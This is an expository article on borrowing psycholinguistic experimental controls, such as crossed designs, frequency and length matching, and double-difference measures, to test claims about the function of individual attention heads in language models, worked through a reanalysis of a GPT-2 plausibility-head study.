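# Psycholinguistic experimental controls in attention-head experiments

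## What does an attention-head experiment measure, and what can confound it?

A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which are parallel units that determine how much each token draws on itself and on the other tokens available to it. Researchers who try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings often assign a function to a single head, usually by comparing how the head behaves on different sentences. Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, have long made similar comparisons with human readers and have developed controls for the ways such comparisons mislead.

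In the sentence "She liked the marinated lamb", "lamb" could mean an animal or its meat, and "marinated" indicates the meat. If one head, at the token "lamb", places most of its attention on "marinated", a researcher might call it a disambiguation head. *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) reports this pattern in a small model. Here the researcher measures how much of the attention from "lamb", the target, goes to "marinated", the cue.

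The observation fits other descriptions equally well. "Marinated" is the token just before "lamb", the rarest word in the sentence, and an adjective modifying the target noun, so the head may be responding to any of these properties. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, a survey by Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), lists heads that attend to the preceding token, to the least frequent tokens in a text, and to adjectival modifiers. The original sentence alone can't show which kind of head this is, but other sentences can help distinguish them. A previous-token head (or 1-back head) would attend to "the" in "She liked the lamb". A rare-word head would attend to "zither" in "She left the zither near the lamb", and an adjective head would attend to "big" in "the big lamb", though neither word indicates which sense of "lamb" is meant.

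### From tokens to attention weights

Inside the model every token has a vector, a list of numbers that each layer updates. A head multiplies this vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what a token is looking for, the key encodes what a token offers to such a search, and the value is the material that gets passed on. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, compare token $i$ with token $j$ by taking the dot product of $i$'s query and $j$'s key and dividing by the square root of $d_k$, the number of components in a key:

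$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

This is the raw score. The division keeps scores from becoming more extreme as the key dimension $d_k$ grows. If the components of $q$ and $k$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$.

Models that generate text from left to right also apply a causal mask, which stops a token from attending to later tokens. Vaswani and colleagues set the raw scores of later tokens to minus infinity, so their weights are zero. A cue therefore has to precede its target. In "The lamb was marinated", "lamb" cannot attend to "marinated".

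The softmax function then turns the remaining raw scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{n \le i} e^{s_{in}}}$$

(Some papers, including Rivière and Trott's, call the attention weight the "attention score". It is a different quantity from the raw score.)

Suppose each word in "the marinated lamb" is one token, and the head's raw scores from "lamb" to the three words are 1, 3 and 0. The last column gives the weights if the score for "the" were 3 instead of 1.

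| Token | Raw score | $e^{s}$ | Attention weight | Weight if "the" scores 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 | 0.488 |
| marinated | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 | 0.488 |
| lamb | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 | 0.024 |

In the last column, the weight on "marinated" falls from 0.844 to 0.488, although nothing about "marinated" or its match with "lamb" has changed. An attention weight is a share of a fixed total, so it can fall because another word's weight rises. A difference in the cue's weight between two sentences may therefore come from a change elsewhere in the sentence.

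A simple identity separates the two cases. Write $Z_i$ for the denominator of the softmax. It is the same for every token that $i$ attends to, so it cancels when one weight is divided by another:

$$\log\frac{\alpha_{ij}}{\alpha_{ik}} = \log\frac{e^{s_{ij}}/Z_i}{e^{s_{ik}}/Z_i} = s_{ij} - s_{ik}$$

The log ratio of two attention weights from the same token equals the difference between their raw scores. In the table, the log ratio of "marinated" to "lamb" is 3 in both versions because the change to "the" affects neither score. The log ratio of "marinated" to "the" falls from 2 to 0 because the score for "the" changed.

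The cue's raw score can't replace the ratio in comparisons across sentences. Adding a constant to all of a target's raw scores multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor, so every weight stays the same. A raw score of 3 in one sentence and 5 in another may therefore correspond to identical attention. Only differences between raw scores from the same target determine the weights, so a comparison across sentences needs a reference token that is comparable in both. The identity holds for individual weights but not for their averages. If a tokenizer splits "marinated" into pieces and the researcher averages their weights, the log of a ratio using that average is no longer a difference of raw scores.

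### Weight, contribution and ablation effect

A head's attention weights are its easiest property to measure. They show how the head divides its sum over the visible tokens, but not whether the cue then has any effect. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a 2026 review, traces doubts about inferring influence from attention weights to two sets of experiments from 2019. Jain and Wallace found that attention distributions very different from the learned ones could yield identical predictions, and Serrano and Smith found only weak correlations between attention weights and other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace's result means that a researcher cannot tell from the prediction alone which distribution produced it, but it leaves open whether the learned distribution contributed to the original prediction.

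One reason for the gap is that a head passes on value vectors, and these differ in length. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote the output of a head at token $i$ as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

where $x_j$ is the vector of token $j$, $W^V$ and $b^V$ produce the value, and $W^O$ maps the value back into the space that the layers share. They measured a token's contribution as the length of its term in the sum, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$. Suppose that in the example above the transformed value vector of "the" has length 3 and that of "marinated" has length 0.2. Then "the" contributes 0.114 × 3 = 0.34 and "marinated" contributes 0.844 × 0.2 = 0.17. The cue has seven times the weight and half the contribution.

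A similar pattern appears in BERT, a 2018 model without a causal mask. Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia sequences through it and found that the marker separating two passages receives large weights but has short value vectors, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between the two quantities. Rarer words also tended to have longer transformed value vectors. Frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with vector length but only 0.06 with attention weight, or 0.69 and 0.28 when special markers, commas and periods were left out. So a rare cue and a common cue could receive similar weights and still contribute different amounts. These figures are averages over all the heads of one model, and a single head may behave differently.

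Length is also an incomplete measure because vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) account for direction by multiplying a token's attention weight by the relative length of its transformed value vector and by the cosine of the angle between that vector and the output. The result is negative when the vector points away from the output. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention weight alone explained 45% of the variance in this measure for tokens after the first, and 8% for the first token, which is often an attention sink (a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning). Weight and direction together explained 83% for the later tokens. These percentages partly reflect how the measure is built, since attention weight is one of its factors. A removal test gives more independent support. In four models of 7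 to 8 billion parameters, Cunningham and Muça Cirone zeroed the value vectors of each measure's highest-ranked tokens, excluding sinks, and predictions worsened most when the tokens were ranked by contribution weight.

A token that contributes a lot to a head's output may still change the target token's vector only slightly, because the model adds the attention output to the target's existing vector and then rescales the sum. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi et al., 2021) estimates how much of a token's updated vector in BERT-base comes from other tokens. The estimate is 97% based on attention weights, 85% based on vector lengths within the attention heads, and about 19% when the calculation also includes the token's old vector and the rescaling.

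Researchers test whether a model's behaviour depends on a head by ablating it, which means disabling all or part of the head and seeing what changes. A head's contribution and its ablation effect are different quantities, and some studies report both. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026), for instance, measures the average length of a head's output vectors and separately replaces that output with zeros. Zeroing the output tests whether the model needs the head at all. To test whether the model needs the head's attention pattern, an experimenter can disable only the part that directs attention, by setting the head's query and key matrices to zero. If the model adds no bias terms, every raw score then becomes 0, so three visible tokens each get a third of the attention, and the head still passes on value vectors.

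A small ablation effect is weak evidence that a head is unimportant, because the rest of the model can compensate for its removal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when one layer of attention heads was ablated, a later layer took over its function. As a result, a component's direct influence on the output matched the effect of removing it less closely than one would expect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this compensation. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, but ablating it lowers that score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for about 0.3.

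The size of the effect also depends on what the experimenter puts in place of the original activation, commonly zero, the average over a dataset, or the value from another text. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places all of these on one scale, using pairs of sentences with opposite answers. At +1 the component keeps its normal activation, at −1 it takes its activation from the opposite sentence, and at 0 it sits midway between the two, which removes the contrast between them. If a component has activation 3 on one sentence and −3 on its partner, setting it to zero removes the contrast exactly. If it has activation 3 on one sentence and 1 on its partner, setting it to zero on the first sentence puts it at −2 on the scale, further than a full swap would. Zeroing the same head on two sets of sentences can therefore be two different interventions, which may explain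 a difference in effect between the sets. Most of the paper's evidence concerns single neurons and similar directions in four mid-sized models. For whole heads, Ahmad and colleagues have evidence from only one circuit in GPT-2 Small, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed the pattern they propose.

A large ablation effect shows that the model relies on the head for these sentences, but it doesn't show what the head does. Suppose the head in the lamb example is a plain previous-token head. It would still carry information from "marinated" to "lamb", because "marinated" happens to come just before, and disabling it would still make the model worse at telling meat from animal. The ablation result would be the same whether the head has its supposed function or simply attends to the previous token. Something similar happened in the Pythia models, a family of openly released language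 models, where *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that many of the heads with the largest ablation effects, especially early in training, behaved as attention sinks. To find out what a head does, a researcher has to choose sentences for which the competing descriptions lead to different predictions.

### Items, conditions and confounds

Choosing such sentences is a problem of experimental design, and psycholinguistics has standard terms for it. A condition is a level of the variable that the experimenter manipulates. An item is a set of sentences built from the same words and frame, with one version for each condition. The tutorial *Linguistic Experiments with WebExp2* illustrates these terms with a study of how pronouns affect the acceptability of sentences such as "It is you, who I dislike". Each of two positions can hold a pronoun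 or a common noun, so there are four conditions and each item has four versions. The version with two common nouns is "It is cowards, who men dislike". Ideally, the versions of an item differ only in what the experimenter manipulates.

"She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb" form an item with two conditions, the meat sense and the animal sense of "lamb". Any other difference between the sentences is a possible confound, meaning a property that varies with the condition and could produce the observed difference by itself. "Marinated" is rarer than "friendly", it is one letter longer, and a tokenizer may split it into more pieces. If a head attends more to "marinated", any of these could be the reason.

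Whether a variable is a confound depends on the comparison. Position and part of speech cannot explain a difference between the two lamb sentences, because both cues, "marinated" and "friendly", are adjectives directly before the noun. But a researcher who calls something a disambiguation head is usually also comparing the cue with the other words in the same sentence. In that comparison, position and part of speech are perfectly confounded with being the cue, because the cue is the only adjective and the only word directly before the target, and swapping "marinated" for "friendly" doesn't change this.

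Picking sentences at random does not solve the problem either. The tutorial uses the example of testing whether verbs that describe events with more participants are harder to process. If the verbs with fewer participants are also more frequent in the language, a random sample will reproduce that imbalance, so the experimenter has to balance frequency deliberately or include it in the statistical analysis. The same is true of sentences drawn at random from a corpus to test an attention head.

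### Four controls from human experiments

Psycholinguists developed their controls because readers get tired, remember what they have just read and respond to some words more slowly than to others. Four of these controls are relevant to attention-head experiments.

Counterbalancing the items means making each word, or each order, appear equally often in every condition. This controls for the effects of individual words. If "goat" appears only in implausible sentences and people happen to read it slowly, the delay will look like an effect of implausibility.

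Matching on word frequency and length means choosing materials so that both have the same distribution in every condition. People read long or rare words more slowly, and the course handout *Experimental Design* points out that a difference in reading time between two types of sentence may therefore come from the words rather than the sentence type.

A Latin square rotates items across several lists, and each participant reads one list. Each list contains every item once and every condition equally often, so nobody sees two versions of one item. The statistics text *Some terminology surrounding typical experiment designs in linguistics and psychology* explains that a participant who meets the same word twice may process it more easily the second time. Hofmeister's (2012) tutorial slides note that the rotation minimizes differences between the lists but does not rule them out.

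Mixed-effects analysis treats the participants and items in an experiment as samples from larger populations by including random effects for each in the statistical model. Several responses to the same item are not independent, and an analysis that treats them as independent will underestimate the uncertainty in its results. The items are also only a sample of the language, which is too large to test in full. People who invent test sentences tend to think of common words first, and an effect that depends on a few of those words may not hold for others.

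## What does counterbalancing the items remove?

Counterbalancing removes the effects of individual words, such as an attention head's tendency to attend to "plate" in any sentence. In *Plausibility Processing in Transformer Language Models*, Ryu (2023) looked for heads that detect whether a noun is a plausible partner for a verb, using sentences in which such a tendency could be mistaken for detecting plausibility. This early study examined one small model, the 144-head version of GPT-2.

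### Ryu's search for plausibility heads

Ryu took the sentences from *Retrieval interference and semantic interpretation* (Cunnings and Sturt, 2018), an eye-tracking study of human readers. Each of its 32 items is based on a sentence such as "Sue remembered the plate that the butler with the cup accidentally shattered". Replacing "plate" with "letter" makes the verb's object implausible. Replacing "cup" with "tie" makes the distractor, a noun closer to the verb, implausible as the verb's object. Making either replacement, both or neither gives four versions. In a rating study beforehand, readers gave the plausible objects an average of 6.21 on a seven-point scale and the implausible ones 1.80. In the first eye-tracking experiment, readers spent an average of 337 or 343 milliseconds on the verb after a plausible object, depending on the distractor, and 400 or 450 after an implausible one.

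Ryu dropped the items whose key words GPT-2 splits into several tokens, without stating how many remained, and scored each head by how often the verb attended more to the plausible noun than to the implausible one. For head $h$ in layer $l$,

$$\text{Accuracy}_{lh} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big[\text{Attn}(pl_j, v_j) > \text{Attn}(impl_j, v_j)\big]$$

where $v_j$ is the verb of item $j$, $pl_j$ and $impl_j$ are the two nouns, $k$ is the number of items, and the bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The two nouns stand in different sentences, so each comparison sets a weight from the "plate" sentence against a weight from the "letter" sentence. The size of the gap makes no difference. Weights of 0.301 and 0.300 count as much as weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

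A head qualified if its accuracy exceeded 70% both for objects ("plate" against "letter") and for distractors ("cup" against "tie"). Ryu chose the 70% cutoff by judgement. Requiring both noun types was meant to exclude heads that only track the grammatical link between a verb and its object. Ryu reports eighteen qualifying heads, but the printed list contains nineteen. Two of the heads reached 95%.

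To test whether these heads matter, Ryu pruned them by replacing their attention values with zeros and measured the surprisal of the verb, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it. In the intact model, an implausible object raised the verb's surprisal by an estimated 4.81 bits, which makes the verb about 28 times less probable. (The printed *t* of 4.86 doesn't match the printed standard error of 0.84, which would give 5.73, but the effect is significant either way.)

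| Heads removed | Effect of an implausible object (bits) | Effect of an implausible distractor (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.81 | 1.57 (p = .06) |
| The selected heads | 0.77 (p = .15) | 0.71 (p = .19) |
| Eighteen random heads, averaged over 100 draws | 2.40 | 1.70 |
| Head (0, 10) alone | 1.29 | 1.40 |

Pruning the selected heads nearly eliminated the object effect, while pruning random heads halved it. Ryu tested each effect against zero but not against the other. The two effects differ by 1.63 bits, with a standard error of about 0.87 if the estimates are independent. The difference would then fall just short of conventional significance, although a test that paired the results by item might be more sensitive.

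The last row of the table is for head (0, 10), a first-layer head that was selected even though its accuracy was unremarkable. Removing it alone produced 87% of the drop caused by removing all the selected heads. It also raised surprisal by an average of 2.79 bits across the four conditions, compared with 1.89 bits for removing eighteen random heads. When Ryu tested GPT-2 on a Hans Christian Andersen story, removing this head raised the average surprisal per token from 5.47 to 7.27 bits. For 95% of heads, the change was less than 0.1 bits. Ryu concluded that head (0, 10) supports prediction in general and does not specialize in plausibility. Most of the causal evidence for the selected heads therefore comes from one with a much broader role.

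Ryu concluded more broadly that a head's accuracy need not match its causal contribution. Zeng and Doumas (2024) later looked for heads of the kind Ryu describes. In *Illusion of Plausibility with Large Language Models*, they found that plausibility affected surprisal in GPT-2 and GPT-3, but their analysis of attention patterns gave no significant result.

### A head that ignores the verb

A head that attends more to "plate" than to "letter" after every verb would get the "shattered" item right. By Ryu's measure it would appear to detect plausibility, even though the verb did not affect which noun it attended to more. The distractors do not reveal this, because "cup" and "tie" also appear with only one verb.

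This gap was less serious in the original experiment. Cunnings and Sturt measured reading time at the verb, which is the same in all four versions of an item, whereas Ryu measured the attention weight on the noun, which changes between versions. The same materials can therefore control the measured word in a reading study but not in an attention study.

The published list reverses which noun is plausible for only two pairs of objects: "tent" and "tree" appear with both "moved" and "planted", and "glass" and "shirt" with both "cracked" and "wore". Each reversal takes two items, whose surrounding words also differ. The other 28 items never reverse their objects, and no distractor pair is reversed. A head that did not use the verb would get exactly half of the four reversing items right and could get all of the others right, for a maximum accuracy of 94% on the objects.

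Arbitrary preferences would rarely come near that maximum. If a head's choice between two nouns were a coin flip for each of 32 items, the head would exceed 70% about 1% of the time, so one or two of GPT-2's 144 heads would pass for the objects and almost none would pass for both noun types. Nineteen heads are too many to attribute to arbitrary preferences. Plausibility could explain them, but so could any property that the plausible nouns tend to share.

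The items have at least one such property. By a rough count, nine of the 32 implausible objects name a place or a fixed structure, such as "pond", "beach" or "stage", but only one of the plausible objects does ("garage"). Among the distractors the count is eleven to one. A head that always favoured the movable thing, and chose at random when both or neither were movable, would have an expected accuracy of 63% on the objects and 66% on the distractors. A little luck or a second shared property would then take it past the cutoff. It is unknown whether any GPT-2 head has this preference, but Ryu's criteria would not exclude one that did.

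### Reversing the plausible noun

The remedy is to add a verb that makes the other noun plausible. Letters tear and plates don't, so "tore" works here:

| | "plate" | "letter" |
|---|---|---|
| "shattered" | plausible | implausible |
| "tore" | implausible | plausible |

Each noun now appears once in a plausible sentence and once in an implausible one, and so does each verb, which psycholinguists call a crossed design. A head that always prefers "plate" is right after "shattered" and wrong after "tore", so its accuracy is 50%. The same holds for a head that prefers short nouns, common nouns or movable things. The experimenter doesn't have to know which property the head responds to, because any property of the noun alone appears equally often in plausible and implausible sentences. "Tore" also happens to reverse which distractor is plausible, since ties tear and cups don't.

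*Effects of Event Knowledge in Processing Verbal Arguments* (2010), a psycholinguistic study, paired "the mechanic checked" and "the journalist checked" with "brakes" and "spelling", so that each object was likely with one subject and unlikely with the other. Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024) used the same principle in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, a benchmark of 4,374 items for language models. In one item, a piano is in front of Ali, who turns either left or right, and the model must judge whether the piano is now to his right or his left. Each answer is correct in only one context, so a general preference for "right" or "left" cannot yield the correct answer in both.

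The same change would improve the surprisal test. "Letter" might make "shattered" less probable only because it makes every verb of physical action less probable at that point in the sentence. If so, it should also lower the probability of "tore", which the crossed item would show.

Another way to deal with word preferences is to measure them separately and adjust for them. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, gave GPT-2 small fragments such as "The woman by the window is", followed by a choice between "amused", which suits the woman, and "dusty", which suits the window. The model might favour "amused" regardless of the subject. They therefore measured its probability relative to "dusty" after "The woman is" and after "The window is", and used these two values as the ends of a scale:

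$$\sigma = \frac{P(\text{amused} \mid \text{full sentence}) - P(\text{amused} \mid \text{window alone})}{P(\text{amused} \mid \text{woman alone}) - P(\text{amused} \mid \text{window alone})}$$

A value of 1 means the model treats the woman as the subject, and 0 means it treats the window as the subject. The average was 0.94, and it fell to 0.72 when Timkey and Linzen forced four heads that normally attend from verbs to their subjects to attend only to the wrong noun. The model still favoured the true subject. The evidence that these heads have a special role was weak by this measure, because redirecting four random heads had a larger effect in 12% of simulations. With a second measure, based on the model's whole next-word distribution, that figure was 3%.

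Crossing is the simpler option for Ryu's question, and it needs few new words. An experimenter could recombine existing items, for example by pairing "yacht" and "steak" each with both "sailed" and "grilled". The new combinations would need plausibility ratings, since Cunnings and Sturt's cover only the original ones.

### The double difference

Accuracy on crossed items can miss an effect of the verb. A head may attend more to "plate" than to the other noun after both verbs, but by a much larger margin after "shattered". It would score 50%, the same as a head that ignores the verb. A measure that uses the size of the attention scores can distinguish the two heads.

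Write $s_{nv}$ for the raw score from verb $v$ to noun $n$, and split it into four parts:

$$s_{nv} = \mu + a_n + b_v + c_{nv}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall level, $a_n$ is the part due to the noun, $b_v$ is the part due to the verb, and $c_{nv}$ is the part due to the particular combination of noun and verb. Statisticians call $a_n$ and $b_v$ main effects and $c_{nv}$ the interaction. Rosnow and Rosenthal (1995) explain that, in the additive model, an interaction is what remains after removing the other effects.

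Now subtract the score for "letter" from the score for "plate" after each verb. The overall level and the verb's part cancel:

$$s_{\text{plate, shattered}} - s_{\text{letter, shattered}} = (a_{\text{plate}} - a_{\text{letter}}) + (c_{\text{plate, shattered}} - c_{\text{letter, shattered}})$$

$$s_{\text{plate, tore}} - s_{\text{letter, tore}} = (a_{\text{plate}} - a_{\text{letter}}) + (c_{\text{plate, tore}} - c_{\text{letter, tore}})$$

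Both lines contain the same noun preference, so subtracting the second line from the first removes it. The result is the double difference:

$$D = c_{\text{plate, shattered}} - c_{\text{letter, shattered}} - c_{\text{plate, tore}} + c_{\text{letter, tore}}$$

The two plausible combinations have plus signs and the two implausible ones have minus signs. A head that responds only to the noun, only to the verb, or to each separately has $D = 0$. A head whose score rises when the noun and verb fit has a positive $D$.

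In the first layer of GPT-2 this quantity has a direct mechanical meaning. There a query or key depends only on the token and its position, so if all four sentences use the same frame, the definition of the raw score gives

$$D = \frac{(q_{\text{shattered}} - q_{\text{tore}}) \cdot (k_{\text{plate}} - k_{\text{letter}})}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

$D$ is zero if the head produces the same query for both verbs, which makes the first bracket zero, or the same key for both nouns, which makes the second bracket zero. For $D$ to be positive, the head must distinguish the verbs along a direction in which it also distinguishes the nouns. Three of Ryu's selected heads, including (0, 10), are in the first layer, so a researcher could compute $D$ in this form for them.

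In later layers the formula no longer applies, because queries and keys carry context. The causal mask prevents the verb from affecting the noun's key, but the verb's vector already contains information from the noun when a later head computes a query from it, so the query for "shattered" depends on the noun. A researcher can still split the four scores into main effects and an interaction, but the split only describes those four numbers statistically, and $a_n$ is no longer a fixed property of the noun's key. A positive $D$ in a later layer may also arise because an earlier component has already encoded that "plate" fits "shattered", in which case the later head may only be responding to that result.

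### From raw scores to attention weights

Suppose "plate" and "letter" receive weights of 0.30 and 0.20 after "shattered", and 0.27 and 0.18 after "tore". The ratio is 1.5 in both cases, which suggests that the verb does not change the head's noun preference. Subtracting the weights instead gives differences of 0.10 and 0.09. The double difference is therefore 0.01, which suggests that the verb has a small effect.

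The leftover can be much larger, as in a hypothetical first-layer head with no interaction in its raw scores. After "shattered", the exponentiated score of "plate" equals the total for all the other words, and that of "letter" is half the total. After "tore", both nouns fall to a quarter of those values. The weights are then 0.50 and 0.33 after "shattered" and 0.20 and 0.11 after "tore". Their double difference is 0.08, in the direction a plausibility head would show. It arises because the softmax denominator differs from sentence to sentence.

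Psychologists know this as the problem of removable interactions. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) revisits Geoff Loftus's 1978 argument that an interaction without a crossover depends on the scale of measurement. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, a methods article, lists bounded scales among the situations where the problem arises, and attention weights are bounded between 0 and 1. A crossover, in which "plate" receives more attention than "letter" after "shattered" but less after "tore", is safer evidence. In the first layer, swapping the noun leaves all the other scores from the verb unchanged, so a crossover in the weights implies a crossover in the raw scores. In later layers the other scores can change too, so a crossover in the weights no longer guarantees one in the raw scores.

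Dividing the noun's weight by the weight of a reference word in the same sentence cancels the denominator. "Butler" can serve as the reference because it occurs in all four sentences. The table combines the noun weights from the first example with two possible sets of weights for "butler".

| Sentence | Noun's weight | "butler", case A | Ratio, case A | "butler", case B | Ratio, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
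| plate, shattered | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3.0 | 0.10 | 3.0 |
| letter, shattered | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.10 | 2.0 |
| plate, tore | 0.27 | 0.10 | 2.7 | 0.09 | 3.0 |
| letter, tore | 0.18 | 0.10 | 1.8 | 0.12 | 1.5 |

In case A, the preference for "plate" over "butler" is 1.5 to 1 after both verbs, so the double difference of the log ratios is zero and the head shows only a noun preference. In case B, the preference is 1.5 to 1 after "shattered" and 2 to 1 after "tore". The double difference is log 1.5 − log 2 = −0.29, so the head favours "plate" more strongly when it is implausible. The noun weights after "shattered" are the same in both cases, so they can't distinguish the two cases on their own.

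This method requires the raw score of "butler" to have no interaction of its own. That is certain in the first layer, because the score there depends only on the verb. In later layers, "butler" can carry information about the object noun, which comes before it, and the verb's query may differ as well. Repeating the calculation with several reference words would show whether the result depends on which word is used.

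### What crossing leaves in place

The double difference removes the effects of the noun alone and of the verb alone. All effects specific to the pair remain in $c_{nv}$, including both plausibility and word association. For example, "plate" may occur with "shattered" more often than "letter" does, and "letter" may occur with "tore" more often than "plate" does. A head that had learned only these associations would have a positive $D$.

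Results from EWoK suggest that this is a practical concern. Across 20 models with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters, Ivanova and colleagues found that accuracy correlated strongly with surface features of the crossed items, including word frequency and the performance of a baseline that ignores word order. Human accuracy depended on these features weakly or not at all. Items with different surface features may also differ in difficulty, so the correlations do not prove that the models relied on word association. They do show that model accuracy still varied with surface features even though the items were crossed. These results concern the models' outputs, not individual heads.

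Association can influence human readers too. Paczynski and Kuperberg (2012) recorded the N400, a brain response that is typically larger for less expected words. Animate nouns that violated readers' knowledge of real-world events produced a much smaller N400 when they were related in meaning to the context. Relatedness did not have this effect when the noun was inanimate and the verb required an animate one.

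Separating plausibility from association therefore requires pairs in which the more plausible noun is not the more closely associated one. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) notes that tests of plausibility, unlike tests of which nouns a verb typically takes, emphasize events that are atypical but plausible. A butler could easily shatter a paperweight, though few texts mention it. "Hammer" is closely associated with "shattered", but hammers rarely shatter. If a head attends more to "hammer" than to "paperweight" after "shattered", and a comparison with other verbs rules out a general tendency to attend to "hammer", association explains the result better than plausibility does.

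## What does matching on frequency and length remove?

Crossing requires words that can appear in both conditions, which is impossible in some comparisons. If a researcher asks whether a head attends more to animate nouns than to inanimate ones, "goat" always belongs to one condition and "plate" to the other. The two sets of nouns may also differ in frequency or length, and matching means choosing them so that they don't. Matching is a weaker control than crossing because it removes only the effects of properties the researcher has thought to measure, while crossing removes the effect of every property of the nouns alone.

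Psycholinguists match on frequency and length because people read rare and long words more slowly. Frequency can also confound a study of attention heads. If the animate nouns in a study are rarer than the inanimate ones, a head that responds to rare words will look like one that responds to animacy.

### Pairs, distributions and covariates

Word frequencies span several orders of magnitude, so researchers usually compare them on a logarithmic scale. On the Zipf scale, a word that occurs once per million words has a value of 3, and each further point makes a word ten times as frequent:

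$$\text{Zipf} = 3 + \log_{10}(\text{occurrences per million words})$$

In pairwise matching, the researcher pairs each animate noun with an inanimate noun of the same length and nearly the same Zipf value, so the analysis can compare the two nouns directly. Matching by distribution only requires the two sets to have the same spread of frequencies and the same spread of lengths, so a word doesn't need a partner that matches it on both. Equal averages are not enough. A set of words all at Zipf 3 has the same average as a set split evenly between 1 and 5, but a head that responds only to words below 2 would respond to half of the second set and none of the first.

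A researcher can also leave the sets unequal and adjust for the difference in a regression:

$$y_w = \beta_0 + \beta_1 C_w + \beta_2 F_w + \beta_3 L_w + \varepsilon_w$$

Here $y_w$ is the head's measurement for word $w$, such as the log ratio of the word's attention weight to that of a reference token. $C_w$ is 1 for animate nouns and 0 for inanimate ones, $F_w$ is the Zipf value, $L_w$ is the length, and $\varepsilon_w$ is the remaining variation. The coefficient $\beta_1$ estimates the difference between an animate and an inanimate noun of equal frequency and length. The regression keeps all the words but assumes that frequency and length have linear effects. If nearly all the animate nouns are common and nearly all the inanimate ones are rare, the estimate depends almost entirely on that assumption.

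### When are two sets matched?

Many experimenters run a significance test on the nuisance variable and call the sets matched if the test finds no difference. Sassenhagen and Alday (2016), in *A common misapplication of statistical inference*, found the practice widespread and argue against it. One problem is that the same imbalance can pass the test in a small study and fail it in a large one. Suppose the animate nouns average 0.3 Zipf points more than the inanimate ones, which makes them about twice as frequent, and the standard deviation within each set is 0.7. With 12 nouns per set, the *t* statistic is 1.05, which is far from significant, so the sets would count as matched. With 100 nouns per set, *t* is 3.03, which is significant (p = .003).

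The test is also inappropriate because it draws an inference about the populations the words came from, whereas the confound lies in the words the experimenter used, whose frequencies are already known. Sassenhagen and Alday recommend including the nuisance variables in a regression instead. The regression also shows how much an imbalance matters. If the head's log ratio changes by 0.2 for each Zipf point, an imbalance of 0.3 points contributes 0.06. That is negligible beside a difference of 0.5 between conditions, but it would account for most of a difference of 0.08.

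A non-significant result is equally weak support for the claim that a head treats two conditions alike. Here the researcher does want to generalize beyond the words in the study, and *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, recommends an equivalence test. The researcher decides in advance the largest difference that would count as negligible, then tests whether the observed difference is reliably smaller.

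Each variable added to a strict match shrinks the supply of words, which limits how many variables researchers can match in practice. If five independent requirements are each met by one word in four, only about ten words in a vocabulary of 10,000 meet them all. In the subtitle of *Making up materials is a confounded nuisance*, Cutler (1981) asked whether psycholinguists would be able to run any experiments at all in 1990.

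### Whose frequency, and whose length?

Frequency norms for human experiments come from samples of language, such as film subtitles, that approximate a reader's experience. For a claim about a language model, word counts from its training corpus are in principle a better measure, because they come from the text the model learned from.

Frequency norms can still be a usable substitute. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) used linear regression to predict 58 word properties, including frequency norms, from the activations of ten models. Information about frequency was most accessible in the early layers. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) took Zipf values from a general-purpose word list and found that seven models assigned lower probabilities to sentences with rarer words. The rank correlation between frequency and probability was at least .979 in every model, but it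 was calculated from averages over large groups of sentences. The norm for a single word can be very inaccurate, and in a study with thirty words per condition, a few such errors could unbalance the sets.

Norms and training counts are most likely to diverge where the genres differ. The Pile, the public corpus used to train the Pythia models, contains code, scientific papers and court opinions, so "theorem" and "appellant" are probably far more common in it than in film subtitles, and "darling" less common. Norms also usually count "plate" and "Plate" as one word, but a tokenizer may have separate tokens for the two, and different tokens again when they follow a space. A word that the tokenizer splits has no token count of its own, and the counts for its pieces include their occurrences in other words. Researchers can count tokens exactly for Pythia, but OpenAI never released GPT-2's training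 corpus, so a study of GPT-2 has to rely on norms or on a similar public corpus.

A human reader's eyes cover every letter of a word, but a model receives a single-token word as one index number, whether the word has three letters or twelve. (Words that take several tokens do occupy more positions in the sequence.) For single-token words, length can therefore only be a proxy for other properties. Long English words tend to be rarer, and more of them are abstract nouns with suffixes such as "-tion" and "-ness". Even after a researcher matches words on training counts, a difference in length may signal a difference in meaning or word structure. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, matched single-token words on length for this reason, calling it a conservative proxy control.

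### Frequency bands and circuits

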